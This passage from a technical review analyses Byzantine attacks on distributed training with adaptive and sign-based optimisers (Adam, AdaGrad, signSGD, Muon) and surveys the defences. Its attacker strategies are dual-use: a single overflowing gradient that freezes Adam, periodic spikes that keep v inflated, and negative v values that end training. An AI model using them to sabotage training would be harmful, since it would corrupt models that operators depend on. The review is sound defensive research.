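Allouah and colleagues attribute the improvement to good starting points. With ARC, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, so the attacker cannot push a well-initialised model far in one step. They prove that if the honest gradients are bounded at the start, the error can fall below the floor in the 2023 theorem when b/n is close to the breakdown point. This condition excludes problems like the ten-worker tie with a very distant z. The first ten-worker example has small gradients from the start, so its error of 0.1 remains. The theorem is also of little use for small systems,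 because its constants are so large that it covers at most one value of b when there are fewer than about 1,280 workers.

### Models that fit every worker's data

The floor disappears if ζ = 0, which means that all the honest gradients are zero at the same point. A model meets this condition if it has enough parameters to fit every worker's data perfectly. As training approaches such a point, the honest workers agree more closely, so a false vector must be closer to the honest gradients to go unnoticed. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the gradient then goes to zero at the same rate as when all workers draw from the same data, provided that B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant of the robust rule. In their measurements on MNIST, B² fell as they widened the network.

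However, the proof requires the workers to be very similar. With c = 1 and a fifth of the workers Byzantine, B² must be below 1/12, and workers that each hold a single class can easily exceed that. For a larger B², a positive ζ² can still satisfy the heterogeneity condition over the region where training takes place, but the guarantee then includes the floor again.

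## How malicious gradients act on Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad

SGD's step is proportional to the aggregate, so the harm from a false gradient is proportional to the error it causes in the aggregate. Adam and RMSProp divide by √v, and AdaGrad divides by √s, which cancels the overall scale of the gradients. The division also makes the current step depend on gradients from much earlier steps, so one false value can slow training for thousands of steps.

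### Scale cancels

An attack that multiplies every aggregated gradient by the same positive number barely changes Adam's steps, because it scales both m and √v by that number. Only the small constant ε keeps the two factors from cancelling exactly.

In the noise-free example, two of ten workers sent −c times the true gradient. This slowed SGD from 44 steps to 75 at c = 1 and to 228 at c = 3, but in both cases Adam followed the same path as without an attack.

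At c = 5, which reverses the average, SGD climbs at a fifth of its normal descent speed, while Adam climbs at full speed. Adam descends normally at c = 3.9 and climbs just as fast at c = 4.1, although the average is only 2% as large as the true gradient in both cases.

At full speed, Adam moves about η per step, however steep the loss. On the loss x²/2, starting at x = 10 with η = 0.1 and c = 5, SGD reaches x = 72 after 100 steps because its steps grow with x, while Adam reaches only about 21. Dividing by the root of the averaged squared gradients makes Adam easier to reverse but limits how fast it can diverge.

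When the two Byzantine workers sent a constant −20, the average gradient was zero at x = 5. Adam's m also averages to zero there, so Adam settles at the same point as SGD and has the same error floor.

### What noise changes

Gradient noise softens the reversal because v also contains the variance of the aggregate. If the aggregate has mean a and variance s², Adam's average step is roughly

η a / √(a² + s²).

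When s is much larger than a, the noise sets the denominator, and the step becomes proportional to a again, as in SGD.

The table applies this formula to the ten workers when each honest gradient has noise σ and each Byzantine worker sends −c times its own gradient. The variance of the average is σ²/10 without an attack and at c = 1, but 0.58σ² at c = 5, because the Byzantine workers also multiply their noise by 5. The entries are calculated average steps in units of η, and a negative step moves uphill.

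| True gradient | No attack | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10σ | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| σ | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.25 |
| 0.1σ | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.03 |

In the last row, the attack with c = 1 cuts Adam's speed to 62% of normal, close to SGD's 60%. At c = 5, Adam climbs the loss at less than a tenth of its normal speed, while SGD climbs at a fifth of its own. An attacker who sees the honest messages can avoid Adam's slower climb by sending −c times the honest mean, including its noise. The average is then a multiple of the honest mean, and Adam's normalization cancels the scale exactly.

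Noise also helps the attacker because ALIE shifts each entry by z honest standard deviations, and Adam divides by a quantity that is likewise proportional to the noise. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine, z = 1, the gradients are combined by plain averaging, and an entry's true gradient is zero. The average is off by 0.2σ and its noise has standard deviation σ/√20, so v is about 0.04σ² + 0.05σ² = 0.09σ². Adam's average step is then 0.2η/0.3, or two-thirds of η, always in the same direction.

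Making batches 16 times as large cuts both the shift and the noise to a quarter. SGD's error also falls to a quarter, but Adam still takes two-thirds of a full step in entries where the true gradient is zero. Larger batches do help Adam in entries where the true gradient is not zero, since a gradient of 0.05σ is then enough to offset the shift, compared with 0.2σ before.

### A single spike

This hypothetical calculation shows how long v retains a false value. One parameter has a steady gradient of 1, and training has run long enough for Adam's m and v to be 1. The aggregate jumps to 1,000 for one step, then returns to 1. Under plain averaging, one Byzantine worker among ten could cause this by sending 9,991.

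SGD moves by 1,000η and then continues as before. Adam computes

m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,001.

Since √v is about 31.6, the step is 3.2η. The excess in m then falls by 10% per step while v hardly changes, so the later steps add up to roughly nine times the first, and the spike moves the parameter by about 32η in total.

After that, m is back at 1 but v is still much larger. After k steps, v is about 1 + 1,000 × 0.999ᵏ, and the step is η/√v. Adam's steps stay below half their normal size while v exceeds 4, which requires 0.999ᵏ > 0.003 and lasts about 5,800 steps. Over the whole recovery, Adam loses the equivalent of about 5,600 normal steps of progress.

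For RMSProp with a decay rate of 0.9, v jumps to about 100,000 and the step is 1,000η/316, or about 3.2η. The excess in v then shrinks by 10% per step, so it falls below 3 after about 100 steps.

AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients, s, never decays. If the spike comes at the start, s is 1,000,000 + t at step t, compared with t in a run without the spike. The parameter's speed relative to that run is √(t/(1,000,000 + t)), which stays below one half until t is about 333,000. By then the parameter has covered only 27% of the distance it would have covered without the spike.

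| Optimiser | Move at the spike | Total move from the spike | Steps below half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1,000η | 1,000η | 0 |
| SGD with momentum, β = 0.9 | 101η | about 1,000η | 0 |
| AdaGrad | η | η | about 333,000 |
| RMSProp, decay 0.9 | 3.2η | 3.2η | about 100 |
| RMSProp, decay 0.999 | 32η | 32η | about 5,800 |
| Adam | 3.2η | 32η | about 5,800 |

The two RMSProp rows show that recovery time depends on the decay rate of v, regardless of the optimiser. With typical learning rates of 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, the parameter jumps by 100 under SGD and by 0.03 under Adam. SGD would return within dozens of steps on a simple bowl-shaped loss, but a jump that large can ruin a neural network.

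A larger spike barely increases Adam's jump, because the total cannot exceed 1/√0.001, or 31.6η, but each tenfold increase in the spike lengthens the slowdown by about 4,600 steps. An attacker could also repeat the spike every 1,000 steps with alternating signs, which would mean sending a false vector in only 0.1% of the steps. The jumps would then cancel out, but v would never fall below about 580, so Adam would run at no more than 4% of its normal speed.

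Such rare attacks matter in federated learning, where a server may run Adam on the averaged updates. In the earlier example with 0.01% of workers compromised and 50 drawn per round, a compromised worker took part about once in 200 rounds. With β₂ = 0.999, attacks at that rate are enough to keep v inflated throughout training.

### The cost of a long memory

The same slowdown can occur without an attacker. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, analysed honest gradient noise that contains a rare large value. With β₂ = 0.999, the noise is about −31.6σ in one step out of 1,000 and +0.03σ in all the others. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², so it satisfies the usual assumptions. But another large value tends to arrive before v has decayed after the last one.

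Kim proves that Adam's average progress per step towards the optimum is then at most of order η/√M, where M = 1/(1 − β₂) is the memory length of v. For M = 1,000 that is about 0.03η, although the constant in the proof is as large as 12. Always taking a step of size η based only on the sign of the latest gradient would move in the right direction 999 times out of 1,000.

Kim also derives a convergence bound from this. On a simple convex problem, the average gradient over the run stays at least 1/(2√M) for Adam, compared with order 1/M for the rule without memory. The result covers only step sizes below a limit that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it sets β₁ = 0, which reduces Adam to RMSProp, so it does not show that a well-tuned Adam must be slow. It does confirm that the memory in v can cause the slowdown by itself, even when the variance is finite.

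### Gradient clipping and a test with faulty computations

Many training programs clip the aggregated gradient before the optimiser uses it, shortening the vector to a threshold length if it is longer. With a threshold of 2 in the one-parameter example, the spike is clipped to 2 and v rises only to 1.003, so the attack has no noticeable effect.

Clipping protects a model with many parameters less well, because it limits the length of the whole vector. Suppose 10,000 entries each have a steady gradient of 0.01, so the vector has length 1, and the clipping threshold is also 1. A false value of 1,000 in one entry makes the vector about 1,000 long, and clipping divides everything by 1,000. The false entry becomes 1, still 100 times its normal value. By the earlier arithmetic, this parameter jumps by about 30η and then moves at less than half its normal speed for about 1,200 steps, compared with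 15,000 steps without clipping. Clipping greatly shortens the slowdown but hardly reduces the jump, which remains near its maximum.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, measured the effects of faults, rather than attacks, in real training. They trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU and flipped bits inside its matrix multiplications. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. The clipping threshold was 1, and the normal gradient norm was about 2. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, produced norms between 100 and 10¹⁹ before clipping.

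Even with clipping, the size of the updates spiked immediately after a fault. The loss then rose gradually before settling back to slightly above its earlier level. Longer faults caused a larger rise and a slower recovery. In runs of 1,000 steps with the smallest model, a one-step fault at step 500 had no measurable effect on the final loss of 4.30, while a nine-step fault raised it to 4.35.

Frequent faults did more damage. When faults occurred once per 100 steps on average and lasted one to five steps each, the smallest model had a loss of 3.61 after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.50 without faults. Fault-free runs had reached 3.61 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault delayed training by about 30 to 40 steps. This delay is far shorter than the thousands of steps in the example without clipping, but that example concerns one parameter, while the measured loss reflects the whole model.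 The experiment does not separate the effect of m from that of v.

Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient stopped training. Its square made v infinite, and dividing by infinity reduces every later update of the affected parameters to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of any gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large to represent. A Byzantine worker could therefore freeze Adam with one finite number, which a check for infinite values in the messages would not catch. An operator would notice at once if the same number threw SGD's parameters far away, but under Adam the parameters just stop changing.

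Altenbernd and colleagues found that when the gradient norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero. They point out that in data-parallel training this would discard the work of every machine for that step, though they did not test it. Adam would then update the parameters using only its old momentum m. If an attacker caused this at every step, m would shrink by 10% each time, and the parameters would move only about nine more steps' worth before training stopped. The gradient becomes exactly zero only if its entries are finite but their norm overflows. An infinite entry multiplied by zero becomes an undefined value, which can corrupt the parameters.

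### Server or workers

In ordinary distributed training, workers send gradients, and the optimiser computes m and v from the aggregate. With an all-reduce, every worker holds identical copies of both. An attacker can influence m and v only through the gradient it sends, and v cannot become negative because it averages squares. A robust aggregation rule limits the false values before they reach either average. However, m still accumulates errors that keep the same sign, as server momentum does.

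Alternatively, each worker can compute m and v from its own gradients, as in worker momentum. This makes v larger than it would be at the server, because the noise has not been averaged across workers. If noise dominates, v is about σ² at a worker but σ²/n at the server, where n is the number of workers, so with 16 workers the same η gives steps a quarter as long.

When workers send m and v separately, an attacker can directly change the step size. Suppose the server averages the values from eight honest workers, which each send m = 1 and v = 1, and two Byzantine workers, which also send m = 1. If the Byzantine workers each send v = 5,000, the average v is about 1,001 and the step shrinks to 3% of normal. If they send v = −3.95, the average v is 0.01 and the step becomes ten times as long. If they send v = −4.05, the average is negative and has no real square root.

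A server can reject negative values of v, and under plain averaging an understated v then does little harm. If both Byzantine workers send zero, the average v is 0.8 and the step grows by 12%. Robust rules can increase the harm when the workers' data differ. Suppose there are seven honest workers, three of whom rarely see the relevant feature and send m = 0.05 and v = 0.01, while the other four send m = 1 and v = 1. Two Byzantine workers send m = 1 and v = 0. The median of m is 1 and the median of v is 0.01, so the step is ten times as long as it would be without the Byzantine workers. The two medians come from different workers, and no honest worker's own values would produce a step that long.

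If each worker instead computes the ratio m/√v and sends that, the honest messages are 0.5 and 1, and the median lies between these values whatever the two Byzantine workers send. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no entry of an honest ratio can exceed 7.3 in magnitude with Adam's default decay rates, so a server could also discard anything larger.

### Detecting attackers by their gradients

Little research directly examines attacks on Adam, RMSProp or AdaGrad, although there is much theory and experiment on SGD. The work on these three optimisers includes a study of recommender systems, a master's thesis with an unfinished proof, and two papers that are mainly about SGD and add an adaptive variant.

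Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Recommendation System*, studied a system in which the server sends clients the averaged m, v and model parameters. Each client computes a gradient on its own ratings, performs one Adam update and returns the updated m, v and parameters. Existing defences compared the clients' parameters, which works for SGD because the parameters change in proportion to the gradient.

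With Adam, honest and malicious clients can produce similar updates because they share the same averaged m and v. If both averages are 1, an honest gradient of 1 gives m = 1, while a reversed gradient of −1 gives m = 0.8. The updates differ by only 20%, although the gradients are opposite. In a test with 58 honest and 32 Byzantine clients, the parameters of the two groups overlapped, but their gradients were easier to tell apart.

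Chen's group also described a camouflage attack, in which a Byzantine client picks a different gradient that leads to the same parameters. This is possible because a larger gradient does not always produce a larger Adam step. In the first round, when m and v are zero, every positive gradient gives the same step. The client therefore returns normal parameters with a distorted m and v, which the server passes on to all clients. In an experiment with 40% Byzantine clients, this visibly lowered recommendation quality.

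The attack is harder later in training than the paper's formula suggests. For m = v = 1 and an honest gradient of 1, the formula gives −21. With that gradient, m = −1.2 and √v = 1.2, so the step has the right length but the opposite direction. With the default decay rates and this history, a second gradient leads to the same parameters only when the honest gradient is above 51, which is far larger than an ordinary gradient.

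Their defence recovers each client's gradient from the m that the client sends, since g = (m − β₁m̄)/(1 − β₁), where m̄ is the previous average of m. It applies Krum's selection to these gradients and averages the m, v and parameters of the selected clients. They tested it on four data sets, with 20% to 40% of clients reversing their gradients, and it did better than Krum, the trimmed mean and a geometric-median method applied to the parameters. On a music data set with 40% Byzantine clients, its top recommendation was correct 33.7% more often than that of the best alternative.

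The theory behind it is weaker, because its definition of resilience implies little about convergence. Chen and colleagues call a defence Adam-Byzantine resilient if the distances between the selected clients' m, v and parameters and those of the honest clients add up to less than some constant over T rounds. They also give versions for RMSProp, AdaGrad and SGD with momentum. The constant may depend on T, and the proof assumes that all gradients are bounded, including the false ones, so the total over any finite number of rounds is finite even if the server filters nothing. If the constant had to be the same for every T, the distances would have to shrink towards zero, which mini-batch noise prevents.

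### Distributed Robust Adam

*Investigating a Byzantine Resilient Framework for the Adam Optimizer* (Fabris, 2023) compares two ways for workers to share their moments. In Distributed Robust Adam (DRA), each worker sends the ratio m/√v and the server applies a robust rule to the ratios. In Moment Resilient Adam (MRA), each worker sends m and v, and the server aggregates them separately. Fabris tested both methods against SGD, with and without worker momentum, using plain averaging and four robust rules.

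The table shows the final accuracy for each optimiser and attack under the rule that did best. When the workers had similar data, 5 of 15 were Byzantine. When their data differed, 4 of 17 were Byzantine, and the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before applying the rule.

| Test | SGD | Worker momentum | DRA | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data, no attack | 70.3% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
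| CIFAR-10, similar data, ALIE | 17.3% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data, sign flipping | 51.1% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 55.0% |
| MNIST, different data, no attack | 93.0% | 91.7% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| MNIST, different data, ALIE | 28.2% | 41.0% | 80.4% | 9.8% |
| MNIST, different data, sign flipping | 68.9% | 56.3% | 45.1% | 9.8% |

DRA resisted ALIE much better than worker momentum when the workers' data differed, but did worse under sign flipping. It may resist ALIE better because dividing by √v brings the honest messages to a similar scale, which leaves less spread for the attack to exploit, but Fabris does not test this. With similar data on MNIST, DRA and worker momentum were within 0.2 points under ALIE. The results depend on choosing the best rule afterwards, which an operator could not do, and on one set of learning rates per optimiser.

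MRA failed for a simpler reason. The attacks subtracted from v or reversed its sign, as they did with m, and a single negative value was enough to end training because its square root is undefined. When the workers had similar data, the median and the trimmed mean filtered out the negative values. Mixing removed this protection by averaging honest vectors with false ones before the robust rule was applied, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Fabris notes that a server could use negative values to identify attackers, but left out the check because MRA already doubles the aggregation work. The check needs only one comparison per entry, so the 9.8% accuracy is a poor measure of what the method could achieve.

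Fabris also tried to prove that DRA converges when all workers draw from the same data. His bound contains the usual terms for Adam plus two terms for the difference between the aggregate and the honest mean of the ratios, and he found no useful limit for these two. For gradients, the noise variance σ² limits this difference, but no such assumption covers a ratio whose numerator and denominator are affected by the same noise. The Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling, which is 2.3 per entry for the decay rates he used, limits the distance between two honest workers. However, that limit grows with the number of parameters and never shrinks during training, so it cannot prove convergence.

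### AdaGrad step sizes in DynaBRO

The strongest convergence result concerns a simplified AdaGrad. In the adaptive version of DynaBRO, Dorfman and colleagues use the step size

ηₜ = η₀ / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₜ‖²),

where g₁ to gₜ are the server's gradient estimates. The whole model shares this one step size, so the method does not adapt to individual parameters. A single large estimate would slow every parameter at once, and AdaGrad's sum would retain it to the end of the run.

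The server limits such estimates in two ways. It looks for a message that is close to more than half of all messages. If it finds one, it averages all messages within a fixed distance of that message, and otherwise it returns zero. It also drops the correction from a large sample if the correction is larger than noise in honest workers' gradients could produce.

With this method, the operator can set the learning rate without knowing the smoothness L or the Byzantine fraction δ. The method still needs a bound on the gradient noise, and the proof assumes that the loss is bounded. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the noise level, its convergence rate is of order √((δ² + 1/n)/T), which is close to the best possible.

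The adaptive version is less tolerant of workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. It tolerates switches in about √(γT) steps instead of √(T/γ), where γ grows with the Byzantine fraction. For γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is about 30 steps instead of 300, ignoring constants. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether adaptive step sizes inevitably reduce robustness to such changes. Their main image classification experiments used a plain SGD update, so they do not test the adaptive version.

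The result does not carry over to Adam. Even when all workers are honest, DynaBRO's occasional large samples produce rare, large estimates, and the rarer an estimate is, the larger it is. This pattern slowed Adam in Kim's analysis.

### Bant

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) presents Bant, a method that tolerates a Byzantine majority and extends to Adam and RMSProp. The server measures how much a step along each worker's gradient would lower the trial loss, which it computes on a small data set of its own. If one gradient would lower the loss by 0.10, another by 0.05 and a third would raise it, their scores are two-thirds, one-third and zero. Bant averages these scores with earlier ones so an honest worker does not lose its weight after one unlucky batch, but it ignores any gradient that would raise the trial loss in the current step.

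A variant, AutoBant, searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss after the combined update. Both methods have a scaled version that divides the gradients by a per-parameter factor, as Adam and RMSProp do. In scaled AutoBant, the server chooses the weights based on the effect of the scaled step.

The theory requires at least one honest worker, a smooth trial loss and honest workers with similar data. Two errors remain however long training runs. One comes from the differences between honest workers, and the other comes from the limited size of the trial data and is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence of Bant only for convex losses, while AutoBant's theorem also covers non-convex ones. They state that the scaled versions have the same guarantees as scaled methods without attackers.

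The experiments used electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each acting as one worker. The server's trial data were 100 recordings from a public data set. The table shows how well each method detected atrial fibrillation, measured by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect.

| Attack and Byzantine share | Adam, plain averaging | FLTrust | Centred clipping with mixing | Bant with Adam scaling |
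|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Label flipping, 60% | 0.262 | 0.952 | 0.840 | 0.956 |
| IPM, 80% | 0.197 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.946 |
| ALIE, 40% | 0.125 | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.947 |

On this measure, Bant was almost unaffected, but its F1 score, which penalises false alarms more heavily, fell from 0.83 to 0.68 under IPM. AutoBant has the better theory for neural networks but did worse than Bant in most of these tests, with an F1 score of only 0.28 under label flipping. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute its weaker results under some attacks to the small but non-zero weights that its search assigns to Byzantine workers.

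Adam with plain averaging collapsed even under ALIE when two of the five hospitals were Byzantine. This is consistent with the calculation that ALIE's small shift becomes two-thirds of a full Adam step. But the comparison did not include undefended SGD under the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the collapse was due to Adam.

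## Sign, normalised and Muon updates under attack

Adam limits the length of each step, but a false spike in v can still slow it for thousands of steps. Sign updates, normalised SGD and Muon have no v, and their steps are the same length whatever the size of the aggregated vector. A false vector therefore cannot lengthen a step or shorten later ones, but it can turn a step in the wrong direction.

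*Byzantine-Robust Muon* describes sign, normalised and Muon updates with one rule. Each moves the model a distance η in the direction that most reduces ⟨m, x⟩, where m is the aggregated vector, but they measure distance differently. Normalised SGD uses Euclidean length, so its step is −ηm/‖m‖. Sign updates limit the largest change in any single parameter, so every parameter moves by η in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in m.

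Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the momentum matrix M into U S Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 and S holds the singular values, which give the strength of each direction. Muon sets all the singular values to 1 and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ. Implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which are built from matrix multiplications.

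Suppose M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its singular values are 3 and 1. Normalised SGD subtracts η times the matrix with rows (0.63, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.63). The sign update subtracts η from all four weights, and Muon subtracts η from only the two on the diagonal. If an attacker turns M into −0.01M, each method takes a step of the same length as before, but in the opposite direction.

### How much error the updates tolerate

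Let e be the aggregation error m − ∇f, and let ‖·‖* be the measure of size that matches each update: ordinary length for normalised SGD, the sum of absolute entries for sign updates and the sum of singular values for Muon. The step reduces ⟨m, x⟩ by η‖m‖*, which is at least η(‖∇f‖* − ‖e‖*). The difference between m and the true gradient costs at most another η‖e‖*, and curvature at most Lη²/2. Together these give

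f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η‖∇f‖* + 2η‖e‖* + Lη²/2.

With sign updates and small η, the loss is therefore certain to fall if the error is less than half the size of the gradient, whereas SGD's bound allows any error shorter than the gradient. The limit for sign updates cannot be loosened. If the gradient is (1, 1) and the error is (−1.01, 0), the first parameter moves the wrong way and cancels the gain from the second.

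The fixed update length also limits the damage per step. In the ten-worker example with c = 5, where SGD reached x = 72 after 100 steps, normalised SGD reaches x = 20, about the same as Adam.

Muon is sensitive to errors in weak directions. If the momentum matrix M has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an error of −0.2 in the second changes normalised SGD's step by about 2% but reverses half of Muon's update. The loss is nearly flat in that direction, so one step does little harm, but the weights drift by the learning rate η per step for as long as the error lasts.

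### Majority vote

In signSGD with majority vote, each worker sends only the signs of its gradient entries, and the server returns the majority sign for each entry. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, partly to save communication, since a sign takes one bit instead of 32. They also note that signSGD is Adam with β₁ = β₂ = ε = 0.

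A Byzantine worker has one vote per parameter, so sending a larger number has no extra effect. But for an odd number of workers, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median, so the vote shares the median's weaknesses. In the nine-worker ALIE example, four honest values were positive and three negative, and the two Byzantine votes make the result 5 to 4 against the true direction. SGD with the median would move uphill by 0.1η, while the sign update moves uphill by η. Voting on worker momentum helps, as it did for the median. With α = 0.1, six of the seven honest values are positive, so the two Byzantine votes can't change the result.

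Bernstein and colleagues proved convergence when fewer than half of the workers are "blind multiplicative adversaries". Such a worker multiplies its own gradient, entry by entry, by a vector that it chose before seeing that gradient. It can rescale its gradient, randomise the signs or invert them. The attack multiplies the noise term in the convergence bound by 1/(1 − 2δ), where δ is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. This factor is about 1.7 when δ is one-fifth and 5 when δ is two-fifths.

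The proof assumes that gradient noise is symmetric with a single peak. Without that assumption, voting can fail even when every worker is honest. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a gradient entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but on average nine out of ten workers vote for the wrong sign, and adding workers makes the wrong result more likely.

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended the analysis to omniscient, colluding attackers. Their best strategy is simply to vote against the true sign in every entry. If each honest worker votes correctly with probability p, the expected share of correct votes is (1 − δ)p. This exceeds one half only if

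δ < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Honest workers' chance of a correct vote | Byzantine fraction tolerated |
|---|---|
| 100% | below 50% |
| 90% | below 44% |
| 75% | below 33% |
| 60% | below 17% |

Blind attackers do less damage than attackers who know the true sign, because they invert their own noisy gradients, which sometimes have the wrong sign already. If each worker's gradient sign is correct with probability p = 0.6 and 40% of workers invert theirs, the expected share of correct votes is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If the same 40% know the true sign and always vote against it, the share falls to 36%.

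With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, p must exceed 62.5%. For normal noise, the true gradient entry must then be larger than 0.32σ. Smaller entries move in the wrong direction more often than not, so a fixed batch size leaves an error floor. Mengoli and colleagues avoid this in their theorem partly by setting the batch size equal to the number of steps, which lowers the threshold for longer runs. The theorem's condition on p still cannot hold in an entry whose true gradient is almost zero.

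Measurements by Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the 50% limit cannot be reached in ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, every gradient entry had fallen below about 1.15σ by epoch 40. With normal noise, p is then at most 88%, so even the entry with the highest signal-to-noise ratio tolerates at most 43% Byzantine workers.

Mengoli and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 27 workers. With batches of 64, training failed once more than a third of the workers were Byzantine. When 48% were Byzantine, training failed with batches of 256 but still converged with batches of 512. They ran each setting once, and the runs with the largest batches processed over three times as many images per worker as those with the smallest. The attackers also had to estimate the true signs from their own data, so they were weaker than the theorem allows.

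### Normalised momentum

Normalised momentum divides the aggregated worker momentum by its length. Yang and colleagues proved that with this method the average gradient norm falls as T^(−1/4) if all workers draw from the same data and the smoothness constant L is fixed.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* drops both conditions and lets the curvature grow with the gradient, up to L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖. One such loss is x⁴, whose gradient is 4x³. With η = 0.1, SGD converges from x = 2, but from x = 3 its first step takes it to −7.8 and its second to about 182. An attacker who pushes the model to x = 3 can then stop interfering, because SGD diverges from there even with honest gradients. Normalised SGD would return from x = 3 to the minimum at 0 in about 30 steps of 0.1.

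The theorem bounds the smallest expected gradient norm during the run by a term of order T^(−1/4) plus a floor of 4κζ. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps. The T^(−1/4) rate is the same as for SGD with worker momentum, whose bound of order T^(−1/2) applies to the squared norm. The proof requires a momentum weight of 1/√(T + 1) and a step size proportional to (T + 1)^(−3/4), while the experiments used a fixed momentum weight of 0.1 and a step size that shrank more slowly.

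The guaranteed floor in this theorem is high because its κ compares distances instead of squared distances. The argument that gave the lower bound of b/(n − 2b) for squared distances also shows that no rule can have a linear κ below (n − b)/(2(n − 2b)), which is always more than one half. The guaranteed floor is thus at least 2ζ, even with one Byzantine worker among 100, where the unavoidable floor from the heterogeneity bound is only 0.05ζ. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* notes the same limitation for its own linear definition and gives a second guarantee based on squared distances, whose floor shrinks in proportion to √δ.

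The experiments used 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. The MNIST images were sorted by label before they were divided among the workers. Under sign flipping, normalised momentum reached about 86%, while momentum SGD reached 81.8% with a falling learning rate and 76.5% to 78.8% with a constant one. All three methods did about equally well under label flipping and under an attack labelled "mimic". In the "mimic" attack, the Byzantine workers behave honestly for 50 steps and then send −2 times the honest mean, so it is closer to IPM than to the mimic attack that copies an honest worker.

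### Muon with 25 workers

The main experiments in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The class mix varied greatly between workers. Every method used worker momentum with α = 0.1, bucketing in pairs and an approximate geometric median, so only the final update differed.

The strongest of the five attacks, called adaptive in the paper, shifts every entry by 0.45 honest standard deviations against the sign of the honest mean. Unlike ALIE, it always opposes the current direction of training. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the ten classes and five runs.

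| Update | No attack | Sign flipping | IPM | Mimic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.8% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| Normalised SGD | 49.0% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 30.4% |
| Sign | 54.3% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

Muon was far ahead under every attack, but it also led the next best method by 34 points without one. The adaptive attack lowered average accuracy by 14 points for Muon and 13 for sign updates, so most of Muon's advantage comes from faster learning within 500 rounds. The damage was uneven across classes, and the same attack reduced Muon's accuracy on its worst class from 72.4% to 25.1%.

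Fixing the momentum weight at α = 0.1 held SGD back. Under the adaptive attack, SGD reached 24.8% with this weight and 40.9% without worker momentum. Muon did best at α = 0.3, reaching 82.7%, but only 51.0% at α = 0.03. These runs were short, so a long momentum average lagged well behind the model.

More surprisingly, the robust rules did worse than plain averaging in these tests. With Muon, the results were:

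| Rule, with bucketing | No attack | Sign flipping | IPM | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 89.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Centred clipping | 76.3% | 69.6% | 81.8% | 73.2% |
| Median | 70.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 46.7% |

Sign flipping and inner product manipulation (IPM) only shorten the plain mean here, and a fixed-length update removes that difference in scale. Averaging looks safe only because these attacks were mild.

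Data heterogeneity mattered more when more workers were Byzantine. With eight of 25 workers sending IPM vectors, Muon reached 69.1% when the data was very uneven, 86.9% when it was moderately uneven and 90.1% when it was nearly even. This agrees with the floor in the paper's convergence theorem, but the paper does not claim to have measured the theorem's constants or verified its assumptions on neural networks. It also does not claim that five Newton–Schulz iterations are accurate enough for the version of the theorem that covers approximate Muon steps.

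### Muon and AdamW

A second set of runs used the same 20 honest workers in every condition and added five messages. Without an attack, these were copies of the honest mean. The "directional" attack was the adaptive attack made 30 times stronger, with a shift of 13.4 standard deviations. The reversed messages were −5 times the honest mean. The table gives the results for ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer.

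| Optimiser | No attack | Directional | Reversed, × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 64.7% | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Muon | 66.5% | 25.3% | 31.7% |

Muon lost about 5.6 points less than AdamW under the directional attack (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3) and about 8.4 points less under the reversed gradients (4.9 to 12.0). But AdamW received the workers' latest gradients, while Muon received worker momentum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule. The directional attack also scales with the spread of the honest messages, which worker momentum reduces.

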